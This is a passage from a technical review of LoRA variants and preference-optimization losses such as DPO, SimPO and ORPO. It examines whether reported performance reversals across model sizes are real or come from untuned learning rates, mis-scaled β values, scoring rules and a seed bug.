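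With tuned learning rates, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 points apart. Runs of one method typically differed by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, so ten equally good methods would spread over roughly 0.4 points by chance. Some of the 0.84-point gap may be real, but the gap is much smaller than the published gains. The best learning rates differed much more than the scores. PiSSA's was a tenth of LoRA's, and those of two other variants were about 18 times lower than LoRA's. Lee and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the higher curvature of the loss where these variants start.

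A shared learning rate can be fair to two methods even when their best rates differ tenfold. On Qwen3-0.6B, a rate of 3.6×10⁻⁵ lies between the optima of LoRA and PiSSA, and each method scores less than a point below its best there. But at 2×10⁻⁴, LoRA's best rate, PiSSA scores 5.6 points below its best.

The near-tie also holds for larger models, though the evidence is weaker. On models above 1 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues tested only four variants against LoRA, with one run per setting. At rank 128 and a batch size of 128, the five methods were within 0.43 points of each other on mathematics and within 1.75 on programming with Llama-2-7B. With Llama-2-13B, the spread on mathematics was 1.81 points. No variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61 points at that size, so most of this spread must come from a variant that did worse than LoRA.

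### Reversals that tuning removes

The same runs contain several rankings that reverse between models at a fixed learning rate. These are the mathematics scores at rank 128.

| Model | Batch size | Shared rate | LoRA | PiSSA | LoRA, tuned rate | PiSSA, tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 49.6 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
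| Gemma-3-1B | 128 | 1.1×10⁻³ | 20.3 | 16.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 128 | 1.1×10⁻³ | 0.0 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

At a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, LoRA leads PiSSA by 5.8 points on the first model and trails it by 3.1 on the second. At 1.1×10⁻³, LoRA leads by 3.4 points at 1B but fails completely at 7B, where PiSSA still scores 27.8. When the rate is tuned for each method, the two are never more than 0.4 points apart. The models come from different families, so size may not be the cause of the reversals, but a researcher who saw only the scores at a shared rate could easily have reported a scale effect.

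The failure at 7B is worrying because 1.1×10⁻³ was LoRA's best learning rate on the 1B model. On the 7B model, LoRA scored 35.7 at its best rate of 6.3×10⁻⁴ and zero at 1.1×10⁻³, one grid step higher. The zero at 1.1×10⁻³ came from a single run, but DoRA also scored almost nothing at that rate, and LoRA scored zero again at 2×10⁻³. PiSSA's best rate also fell by one grid step between the two models, from 3.6×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻⁴, so the reversal came from the difference in how steeply each method's score falls above its best rate.

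The reversal with batch size on Gemma-3-1B also occurs on the 7B model. At a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, LoRA leads PiSSA by 3.0 points with a batch size of 16 and trails it by 2.7 points with a batch size of 128.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on language and image tasks. Well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most variants, and the learning rate mattered more than the other settings. Lee and colleagues mention one exception, LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2% on a Llama model.

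### What remains at particular ranks

PiSSA's disadvantage at low rank seems to persist after tuning. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, it trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, nearly matched it at 64, and led by 0.22 points at 128 and 0.33 at 256. The lead at high rank is within the variation between runs, but the deficit at low rank also appears in the larger Llama-2-7B. With learning rate and batch size both tuned on that model, PiSSA trailed on mathematics by 1.0 points at rank 8, 0.3 at rank 32 and 0.1 at rank 128. On programming, it trailed by 2.1, 2.7 and 0.2 points at the same ranks.

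Other effects of rank are less consistent. At rank 8, DoRA beat LoRA by about a point on both tasks with Gemma-3-1B, but with Llama-2-7B it led by 0.7 points on mathematics and trailed by 2.3 on programming.

LoRA's rank also shifts the best learning rate. On Gemma-3-1B, the best rate was 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. With LoRA's multiplier held constant, as it was in these runs, Maximal-Update Adaptation predicts a factor of eight, which is within one grid step of the measurement. Lee and colleagues point out that several papers on LoRA variants found no consistent benefit from higher ranks, partly because they used one learning rate for every rank. If a researcher lowers the rank to fit a large model into memory, a change in which of PiSSA and LoRA performs better could come from the rank, the now unsuitable learning rate or the model's size.

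### Eight preference losses at 3B and 8B

The most thorough comparison for preference optimization is by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned eight losses and used about 651 GPU-days. Their main experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with a batch size of 128. They searched learning rates from 3×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

Each loss had its own range of β. At 8B, the best value was 0.0003 for two of the losses, 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO.

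Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Both score an answer by its log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the model's length-normalized probability of the answer, and neither uses a reference model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, win rates on a summarization task with the 3B model rose by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. At 8B, the gains on AlpacaEval were 3.5 and 8.3 points. Without this change, a comparison would have ranked ASFT far below the others, largely because its β was fixed at 1.

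The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for answer length. The last column averages each method's three best settings.

| Method | Type | Best at 3B | Best at 8B | Top three at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
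| NCA | pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

DPO ranks first at 3B and fourth at 8B, and 11 of the 28 pairs of methods change order. None of these changes is good evidence of a reversal. DPO leads IPO by 0.19 points at 3B and trails by 1.36 at 8B, a swing of 1.55 points. The reported errors are around 0.5 points per score at 3B and 0.8 at 8B, so the swing has an error of about 1.4 points if the scores vary independently. In each of the other ten pairs, the lead at 3B is also less than 0.9 points.

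Some of the pairs that change order still show a real effect of scale. ASFT leads SimPO by only 0.07 points at 3B, but SimPO leads by 6.8 at 8B. The 3B difference is too small to show which method was better, so these results don't demonstrate a reversal, but the gap between the methods changed by far more than the reported error.

### A difference that survives tuning

What separates the methods at 8B is whether the loss compares the two answers with each other. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores that a method gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. A pairwise loss depends only on their difference, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each:

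$$\text{pairwise: } \phi(r_w - r_l) \qquad\qquad \text{pointwise: } \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

The pairwise methods lead the pointwise methods by an average of 0.49 points at 3B and 5.13 at 8B. Higher scores at 8B don't account for the wider lead, though they do leave more room for differences. The pairwise methods' average improvement over the supervised checkpoint is 9% larger than the pointwise methods' at 3B and 42% larger at 8B.

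Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the division into pairwise and pointwise methods against all 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the four pairwise methods took the top four places on all four measures of chat quality. On any one measure, this would happen by chance once in 70 times. At 3B, they took the top four places on two of the four measures. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three measures.

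The clearest evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score and differ only in type, such as ORPO and ASFT. A mathematics test with Qwen2.5 adds two new pairs, built on scores from earlier papers (AlphaPO and a forward-KL version of DPO).

| Score | Models and test | Pairwise lead, smaller model | Pairwise lead, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | Llama 3B and 8B, AlpacaEval | 0.04 | 7.43 |
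| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, mathematics | 0.63 | 1.99 |
| AlphaPO | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, mathematics | 0.23 | 2.35 |
| Forward KL | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, mathematics | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The lead grows with size in all four rows. The mathematics tests have checkable answers, so bias in a language model judge can't explain those rows. AlphaPO and forward KL were tested at fewer learning rates than the main methods (only one each at 14B), so the last two rows are weaker evidence than the first two.

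This pattern counts against the view that every difference between methods is a tuning artifact. The most promising objection is that the grid of learning rates was too narrow, but it is weak for the first row, because the best learning rate and β for both ORPO and ASFT at 8B were inside the tested range. ORPO's top score may be partly luck, since its next two settings averaged only 24.4, but the average of its three best settings is still 5.4 points higher than ASFT's.

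### Why the gap might grow and then close

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation based on the model's limited capacity. If a model raises the scores of both answers to a prompt by the same amount $c$, their difference stays the same, and so does a pairwise loss. A pointwise loss changes. For ASFT with a β of 1, the derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

which is zero only if the two scores are equal and opposite. ASFT therefore trains the model to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt as well as their order. The researchers argue that this uses capacity that the model could otherwise spend on pairs it still ranks wrongly.

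They illustrated the idea with very small networks, tuning the learning rate for each loss and size and averaging results over 1,000 seeds. When prompts had no built-in difference in level, all the losses did equally well. When they did, the pairwise losses did clearly better with three hidden units, but the losses performed similarly again with more than four. On this account, a weak model can do neither job well and a strong one can do both, so the type of loss matters for models in between.

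The theory fits the language-model results only loosely. Gorbatovski and colleagues count summarization at 3B as easy (seven of the eight methods won at least 90% of comparisons), chat at 3B as hard and chat at 8B as intermediate. Without a way to measure difficulty in advance, almost any pattern of gaps could be made to fit. The theory does make one risky prediction: the pairwise advantage on a given task should disappear in large enough models. Nobody has tested this above 14B, so the growth from 3B to 8B should not be extrapolated.

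### Best settings that move differently for each method

These sweeps cover several methods at two sizes, so they also offer evidence on whether the best settings of different methods move together as models grow, a question the DPO sweeps left open. The table shows each method's best learning rate in units of 10⁻⁷. An arrow marks a rate at the top (↑) or bottom (↓) of the range.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
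|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 ↑ | 10 ↑ | 5 | 3 ↓ |
| IPO | 7 | 10 ↑ | 10 ↑ | 3 ↓ |
| SimPO | 7 | 6 | 3 ↓ | 3 ↓ |
| ORPO | 5 | 5 | 3 ↓ | 3 ↓ |
| APO-Zero | 3 ↓ | 3 ↓ | 10 ↑ | 3 ↓ |
| NCA | 3 ↓ | 3 ↓ | 10 ↑ | 3 ↓ |
| Cal-DPO | 5 | 3 ↓ | 10 ↑ | 3 ↓ |
| ASFT | 10 ↑ | 7 | 3 ↓ | 7 |

The best learning rate for four methods drops from the highest in the grid at 7B to the lowest at 14B. DPO's best rate also falls, ORPO's and SimPO's stay at the lowest value, and ASFT's rises. If these shifts are real, settings tuned at 7B would handicap only some methods at 14B. Some of the movement is probably noise, because neighboring settings can score almost the same. The best rates hardly change between the two Llama models.

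Of the 32 best rates, 23 are boundary optima, so the true optima may be further apart or closer together than the table suggests. For SimPO on Llama 8B, the researchers tried only one rate, taken from earlier work. The upper limit of 10⁻⁶ looks particularly tight for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues used the same dataset, batch size and epoch count and found a best DPO rate of 4×10⁻⁶, though for Qwen3 models. A wider grid might therefore raise the scores of DPO and IPO at 8B, as well as those of the three pointwise methods at the lower limit, but we can't tell from these runs which group would gain more.

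The best ratio of learning rate to β varies less between the two Llama models than between methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted AlpacaEval scores against this ratio for every run and found that each method's curve has a similar shape at 3B and 8B, shifted slightly sideways. From 3B to 8B, the best ratio rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 3×10⁻⁴ for DPO and falls from 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ for ORPO. These shifts are small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two methods, so the best ratio from a 3B sweep is a reasonable starting point for the same method at 8B but useless for a different one. The plots also show that methods with a reference model lose less when the ratio is badly chosen, though their peak scores are no higher as a result.

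Even in this study, the researchers tried more settings for SimPO at 14B than at 7B. SimPO's margin γ is usually set through its ratio to β. On Qwen2.5 7B, they tried ratios from 0.1 to 1.0 and found 0.8 best. At 14B, they added four smaller values and found 0.05 best. SimPO trailed Cal-DPO and ASFT by 0.4 and 0.1 points at 7B and led them by 0.5 and 0.7 at 14B. The extra search could have produced part of that improvement, and testing the same four ratios at 7B would show how much.

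### Equal peaks and unequal effort

Methods that perform equally well at their best settings can differ in how hard those settings are to find. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their version of DPO that divides by answer length. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within 0.05 points of each other. In one set of direct comparisons, SimPO won against DPO 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. In another set, DPO won only 44.3% of the time, so nearly equal average scores can hide a modest preference for one method's answers.

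The methods performed quite differently away from their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each method's grid until scores leveled off or became erratic, then compared the full distributions of scores. SimPO and LN-DPO scored higher than DPO on average across their grids. Someone who can try only a few settings should therefore expect better results from either of them than from DPO, although all three would score about the same after a full search. The same advantage would appear in comparisons that rely on default settings, such as Li's test of twenty DPO variants.

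This average depends on where the grid ends, because adding bad settings lowers it. Averaging only the best few settings avoids most of that problem. In the Llama 8B results, ORPO has the highest single score of the eight methods, but it is fourth by the average of its three best settings, behind IPO, SimPO and DPO. The spread of the three best scores is 2.28 points for ORPO and at most 1.00 for any other method, so ORPO is the riskier choice when few settings can be tried.

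The contrast is milder in the LoRA sweeps. At each of the three batch sizes in the main comparison on Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA came within about 10% of the top score at one more learning rate than LoRA did.

Very few studies tune at more than two sizes, and those that do rarely search equally at each. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tuned DPO separately for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. The grids had 48, 32 and 4 combinations, apparently in order of model size, and the last had only one value of β, so the search tends to understate how well the largest model can perform. The study also trained the two smaller models for five epochs and the largest for one, because of limited computing power. It didn't set out to rank methods by size, but a comparison of methods on the same schedule would tune each method least thoroughly at the largest size.

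Comparisons that change only the size are rarer still. Lee and colleagues use four models from three families, and only Llama-2-7B and 13B share a family. Gorbatovski and colleagues use two Llama models from different releases, so only their Qwen2.5 7B and 14B models differ only in size. Each of these pairs differs by a factor of two in parameters, whereas the models in Li's reversal between DPO and SimPO differ by almost a factor of five.

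## A reported reversal between 3 and 7 billion parameters, examined

Li's comparison contains two reversals. Among the offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset, SimPO came last at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT went from first to last. Li attributes the change to model size. Other explanations are possible, because Li trained the 7B models with LoRA at a learning rate typical of full fine-tuning and ran SimPO at a β far below the range its developers recommend.

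### The runs and the scores

Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The offline methods were SFT, DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Li also ran three online reinforcement learning methods, but only at the two smallest sizes because each run needed two GPUs.

Every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 8 and three epochs, and all four preference methods used a β of 0.1. Models up to 3B were fully fine-tuned, while the 7B models used LoRA at rank 16 because Li's training library, oxRL, switches to LoRA by default from 7B.

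The evaluation software scores GSM8K in two ways. The strict score accepts only a number that follows the marker that precedes the final answer in GSM8K solutions. The flexible score uses the last number in the output, with or without the marker. Li's headline results are strict scores. These are the percentages from the original runs.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
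|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | – | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li later retrained the 1.5B models with three different data orders. The strict ranking stayed the same: SFT averaged 54.4, DPO 49.1, and SimPO 38.7.

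To address the objection that LoRA, rather than model size, caused the change at 7B, Li also trained SFT, DPO and SimPO with LoRA at 3B. Li concludes from these runs that scale drives the reversal. Li recommends SFT up to 1.5B and SimPO with LoRA from 7B, and advises against using rankings from models of 3B or less to choose a method for 7B.

### SimPO's lead depends on how the answer is read

By the flexible score, DPO leads SimPO at all three sizes, by 6.8 points at 1.5B, 2.4 at 3B and 4.0 at 7B. At 7B SimPO drops from first of five to fourth, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7.

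Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to good formatting and suggests that methods without a reference model learn the required format more easily. But good formatting alone can't produce this gap, because an output that ends with the marker and the right number is correct under both scores. For the strict score to be 4.9 points higher, at least 4.9% of SimPO's outputs must contain the right answer after the marker and then end with a different number. The 7B SimPO model probably kept writing after it had answered.

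The flexible score therefore understates what this model can do, just as the strict score does for models that omit the marker. If we take the higher of the two scores for each method, SimPO gets 85.8, DPO 85.0 and SFT 80.3, so SimPO and DPO are practically tied.

The format explanation also fits the 3B results poorly. SimPO had no reference model at that size either, yet its strict score was 33.7 points below its flexible score, the largest gap of any trained model. At 7B, Li orders the methods by reliance on a reference model (SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO), but only SimPO lacks one, so the other three methods offer little support for the explanation.

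SFT still falls under flexible scoring, where it leads DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trails it by 4.7 at 7B. This reversal is better supported than SimPO's rise, even though SimPO's is the one in the abstract.

The marker strongly affects the untrained models' strict scores, which are 19.6, 31.2, 10.7 and 75.8 from the smallest size to the largest. The 3B model scores lower than the 0.5B model, but its flexible score of 62.9 shows that it usually got the right answer and left out the marker. In nano-verl's *Algorithm Baselines* (2025), the same 0.5B model scores 36.4 on GSM8K before any training. That is higher than the roughly 34 points Li's offline methods reached after training, so a good part of their gain at that size may have come from learning where to put the answer.

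At 1.5B the spread between methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 on the average of three general reasoning tests. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task a model trains on. Li also counts SimPO's rise to second place on MATH as a change in ranking, but with 5,000 test problems the random error on a difference between two scores is about 0.9 points, more than the entire 0.54-point spread. At 7B SimPO had the lowest average of the five methods on the general tests, also by a margin too small to interpret.

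### Random error in the test and in training

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that solves a fraction $p$ of them, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/1319}$, or about one point near 85%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.4 points if their errors are independent. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points, so chance could easily account for it. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. For example, if they disagreed on 12% of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.95 points and the lead would be borderline.

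The 9.4-point gap between SimPO and SFT is about six standard errors, so noise in the test questions can't explain it. The 7.4-point gap between DPO and SFT is also well outside that noise. The same noise can't explain SimPO's 10-point strict deficit against DPO at 1.5B either.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge. Li found that the code had never passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so every "seed" of an offline run used the same order and nearly all repeats had identical scores. Li disclosed the bug, fixed it and retrained all five offline methods at 1.5B. The original order was lucky for the two methods at issue, SimPO and DPO. All three new SimPO scores (36.9, 38.1 and 41.1) are below the original 43.4, and all three new DPO scores are below the original 51.2.

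The check at 3B is limited. It includes only two DPO scores, 16.45 and 12.43, and one SimPO score, 6.90. The 16.45 and 6.90 exactly match the original scores. Since the fix changed every method's score at 1.5B, these two may have been carried over from the old runs.

Li didn't repeat the check at 7B. The two seeds per method there share one data order, so each 7B score is effectively from a single run. Changing the data order shifted SimPO's average by 4.8 points at 1.5B, and a shift half that size would erase its lead over DPO at 7B. Scores may vary less with LoRA at a low learning rate than with full fine-tuning, but nobody has measured this in Li's set-up.

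### LoRA at a full fine-tuning rate

Li describes the LoRA check as a 2×2 factorial, which would cross two model sizes with two ways of training, but the check covers only three of the four combinations.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7B | not run | 10⁻⁶ |

Comparing the two cells in the top row shows how LoRA affects the ranking at 3B. The right-hand column compares the two sizes under LoRA. Without a full fine-tuning result at 7B, we can't tell whether LoRA affects the ranking differently there than at 3B. SimPO could still rank last at 7B with full fine-tuning, and the advice to prefer it would then apply only to LoRA users.

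The learning rate is the same in all three cells, so the check can't distinguish the effect of size from that of a badly suited rate either. For SFT, 10⁻⁶ is about 30 times lower than the best full fine-tuning rate in the sweeps on Qwen3 and Llama, and several hundred to a thousand times lower than the best LoRA rates. For DPO, tuned full fine-tuning rates are mostly between 4×10⁻⁷ and 8×10⁻⁶, so 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable choice up to 3B. If LoRA needs ten times the rate in DPO as well, 10⁻⁶ is perhaps 4 to 80 times too low at 7B. The move to LoRA would then leave DPO somewhat undertrained and SFT severely undertrained.

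This account fits only some of the results. SFT gained 23.2 strict points over the starting model at 1.5B but only 0.6 at 7B, and the 7B gain is about what one would expect from a run that hardly changed the weights. But DPO gained 8.0 points at 7B with the same rate and adapter, so LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ evidently could change the model's answers. SFT also had the best strict score of the offline methods at 1.5B even though its rate was 30 times below the usual optimum, perhaps because the small batch and three epochs gave it many steps. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so with one example per question each run would take about 2,800 steps, compared with 78 to 625 in the Baseten sweep.

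A higher LoRA rate might therefore restore SFT's lead, or it might show that SFT does little to improve a 7B model on this data. The roughly 57 ablation runs listed in Li's budget were all at 1.5B, so none could have tested the rate at 7B. The oxRL documentation mentions no learning rate sweep.

### A β of 0.1 in DPO and in SimPO

SimPO's settings raise a different problem, and it affects the small models as well. A β of 0.1 scales sums over whole answers in DPO but only per-token averages in SimPO. Suppose that both answers in a pair have 200 tokens and that training has made the preferred one more likely by an average of 0.05 nats per token, relative to the rejected one. Suppose also that the two were equally likely per token at the start. The quantities inside the two losses are then

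$$\text{DPO: } 0.1 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 1.0 \qquad\qquad \text{SimPO: } 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

SimPO then subtracts its target margin γ, which Li set to 0.5, giving −0.495, almost its starting value. The table shows both losses as the gap grows and includes, for comparison, one of the settings that Meng and colleagues selected for a Llama 3 8B model. Gradient weights are relative to their values at the start of training.

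| | DPO, β = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | SimPO, β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.974 | 1.313 |
| Loss at a gap of 0.05 | 0.313 | 0.971 | 1.241 |
| Weight at a gap of 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Weight at a gap of 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Gap that meets the target | none set | 5 | 0.5 |

With Li's settings, SimPO's loss gives nearly full weight even to pairs the model already orders correctly. To meet the target, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β, or 5 nats, which makes the geometric mean of its token probabilities about 148 times as high. Meng and colleagues used γ/β between 0.12 and 0.8 for their four main models.

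On 200-token answers, a SimPO β of 0.1 is like a DPO β of 0.0005. Li's configuration shows 0.1 for both losses, but SimPO's limit on how far training pushes the model was about 200 times weaker. The factor would be smaller for shorter answers, but still large.

Li's training curves at 0.5B look the way the formula predicts. DPO's loss fell, while SimPO's stayed higher and its validation loss was flat. Even if training had widened the average gap by one nat per token, the SimPO loss would have fallen only from 0.97 to 0.91.

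The weak brake at a β of 0.1 doesn't have to produce a bad model. With Adam, SimPO still learns at that setting, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves. The switch to LoRA at 7B could therefore matter here too. By the square-root rule, Li's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at a batch size of 8 corresponds to about 4×10⁻⁶ at the batch size of 128 that Meng and colleagues used. That is four times the highest rate they tried, and Li trained for three epochs instead of one. If LoRA acts like full fine-tuning at a tenth of the rate, the 7B runs had the equivalent of 4×10⁻⁷, which is within the range Meng and colleagues searched. In that case, SimPO would have trained much too hard up to 3B and about right at 7B.

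Two of Li's results count against this explanation of SimPO's rise as an artifact. LoRA should also have rescued SimPO at 3B, but Li concludes from the 3B runs that LoRA was not the cause. And if SimPO had badly overtrained the 1.5B model, other abilities should have suffered, yet that model scored 26.7% on MATH, against 26.5% for DPO, and was only 0.2 points behind DPO on the general tests. The β of 0.1 is clearly outside the recommended range for SimPO, but we don't know how many of the 10 lost points it accounts for, or whether it lowered the score less at 7B.

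### Where SimPO's settings came from

Li reports using published defaults for the DPO variants, but the SimPO defaults can't have come from Meng and colleagues. They never used a β below 2.0, and in a later experiment they used a β of 10 and a γ of 3.

The SimPO values match a software default. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documents a tool for a related method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), that offers SimPO as an alternative loss. The tool's defaults include a β of 0.1, a γ of 0.5, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, three epochs and a batch size of 8 per device. A user who selects the SimPO loss without changing β therefore trains SimPO with a value meant for sums over whole answers. Li doesn't say where the SimPO values came from, and the weight decay and learning rate schedule differ from the library's, so the match could be a coincidence.

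Other libraries give SimPO its own default β. PyTorch sets it to 2.0 and gives 2.0 to 2.5 as the typical range. Swift uses 2.0 for SimPO and 0.1 for CPO. "Published defaults" can therefore differ by a factor of twenty, depending on the source.

### Twenty variants of DPO

The same problem affects the larger experiment in Li's paper, which compared standard DPO with nineteen related losses at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the nineteen was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about one point and that practitioners can safely use standard DPO.

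The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, and DPOP, which keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, scored 3.9 points above DPO. Neither difference passed the corrected threshold of $p < 0.0026$. With five seeds per method, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which Li equates to one point, is about 20% at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 and about 2% at the corrected one. Li states that it is 80%. Given the spread that Li measured for DPO, a variant would need to lead by roughly 8 points to be detected 80% of the time.

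It's also unclear what the spread between seeds measures. Twelve of the variants ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which Li traces to the shuffling bug. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so identical models should have had identical scores. Yet Li reports a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every variant.

Several variants showed signs of unsuitable settings. SPPO's loss rose to 84 and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, although both still scored about 52%. AlphaPO, which generalizes SimPO and also uses per-token averages, came second to last, ahead of only SimPO. If both used the same scale of β, the two worst results of the twenty could have the same cause.

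ORPO plausibly came first because its loss includes an SFT term, which has little to do with preferences. SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B, and ORPO's 53.9% is almost the same as SFT's 54.4%. Meng and colleagues saw a similar effect on GSM8K after training on chat preferences. Nearly every method lowered the score in at least one of their set-ups, while ORPO mostly maintained it, and adding an SFT term to SimPO raised its score from 55.7% to 64.1%.

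Li argues that tuning each variant is unlikely to change the outcome because no variant won significantly. But results at default settings don't show how much tuning could help, and in tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, tuning β alone improved one loss function's result on summarization by 43 points. Li's broader view may still be correct for small models, but the evidence for it comes from that tuned comparison rather than from the twenty variants. With tuning, all eight loss functions scored within about a point of each other on chat at 3B.

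### The training data and the starting models

SFT could also fall behind at 7B because of the solutions it trains on. GSM8K's solutions are short. They may be better than anything a 1.5B model would write itself, while a 7B model may reason more reliably in its own longer style. If Li's SFT runs used those solutions, imitating them would help the small model and hold back the large one at any learning rate. The reversal would then be a real effect of scale, but it would depend on the data and might not appear if SFT used better solutions.

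The 3B results suggest that something in the training harmed the model. By the flexible score, the starting model solved 62.9% of the questions, and every method lowered this, to 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. After SFT, the 3B model also scored below the 1.5B model, which solved 55.6%. Short training solutions could cause this, as could a learning rate too high for full fine-tuning of that checkpoint. Because all three methods made the model worse at finding the answer, their ranking at 3B is a poor baseline for a claim about what happens between 3B and 7B.

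The running times also cast doubt on whether only model size changed. A 3B run took 12 or 13 minutes, less than most 1.5B runs, while a 7B run with LoRA took at least five and a half hours. A model 2.3 times as large should not need 25 times as long for the same data and number of epochs. The 7B runs may have moved data in and out of GPU memory, which is slow but would not affect the comparison, or the number of training steps may have differed between sizes.

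The starting model affects results even when size is fixed. Meng and colleagues reported these GSM8K scores before and after training on chat preferences, with both methods tuned for chat.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained from the base model | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained from the base model | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
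| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

Among models of nearly the same size, SimPO ranges from 7.1 points behind DPO to 0.9 ahead. The data didn't involve mathematics, so these scores don't predict Li's. But they do show that results from one checkpoint per size are weak evidence that size changed the ranking, particularly when the 3B and 7B checkpoints differ in answer format as much as Li's do.

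### Runs that would decide it

Li's scores don't establish what caused either reversal. For SimPO and DPO, whether the ranking changed at 7B depends on the scoring rule. For SFT the observed change is clear, but either undertraining with LoRA or a real effect of size could explain it. Nobody appears to have rerun the comparison with tuned settings.

The missing runs at 7B are a LoRA sweep of SFT, DPO and SimPO at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. DPO would need β values of about 0.01 and 0.1, and SimPO would need β values of 2 and 10, with γ between 0.3 and 0.5 times β. At Li's running times and price of $3 per GPU-hour, these 20 runs would cost about $340, roughly half the cost of the original study. Repeating each method's best setting with two more data orders would add about $100. The same runs at 1.5B would cost less than $20. Sweeps at that size with both LoRA and full fine-tuning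 would show how the switch to LoRA shifts each method's best learning rate. Full fine-tuning at 7B would fill the empty cell of the factorial, but it needs more memory than one GPU usually has.

If SFT with LoRA caught up with DPO at 7B when trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, its fall would be a tuning artifact. If it stayed several points behind at every learning rate, the likely cause would be model size or the training data, and training on correct solutions written by the 7B model itself would help separate the two. SimPO's reversal would be genuine if, after tuning, it still trailed at 1.5B and led at 7B, with both gaps larger than the noise and present in both scores.

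The most informative single run for its price is SimPO at 1.5B with a β of 2, which takes 14 minutes and costs about 70 cents. If it closed most of the 10-point gap to DPO, the ranking at the small size would have been wrong, and model size would explain little of the reversal.

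## Pretraining results that changed when settings were tuned at each size

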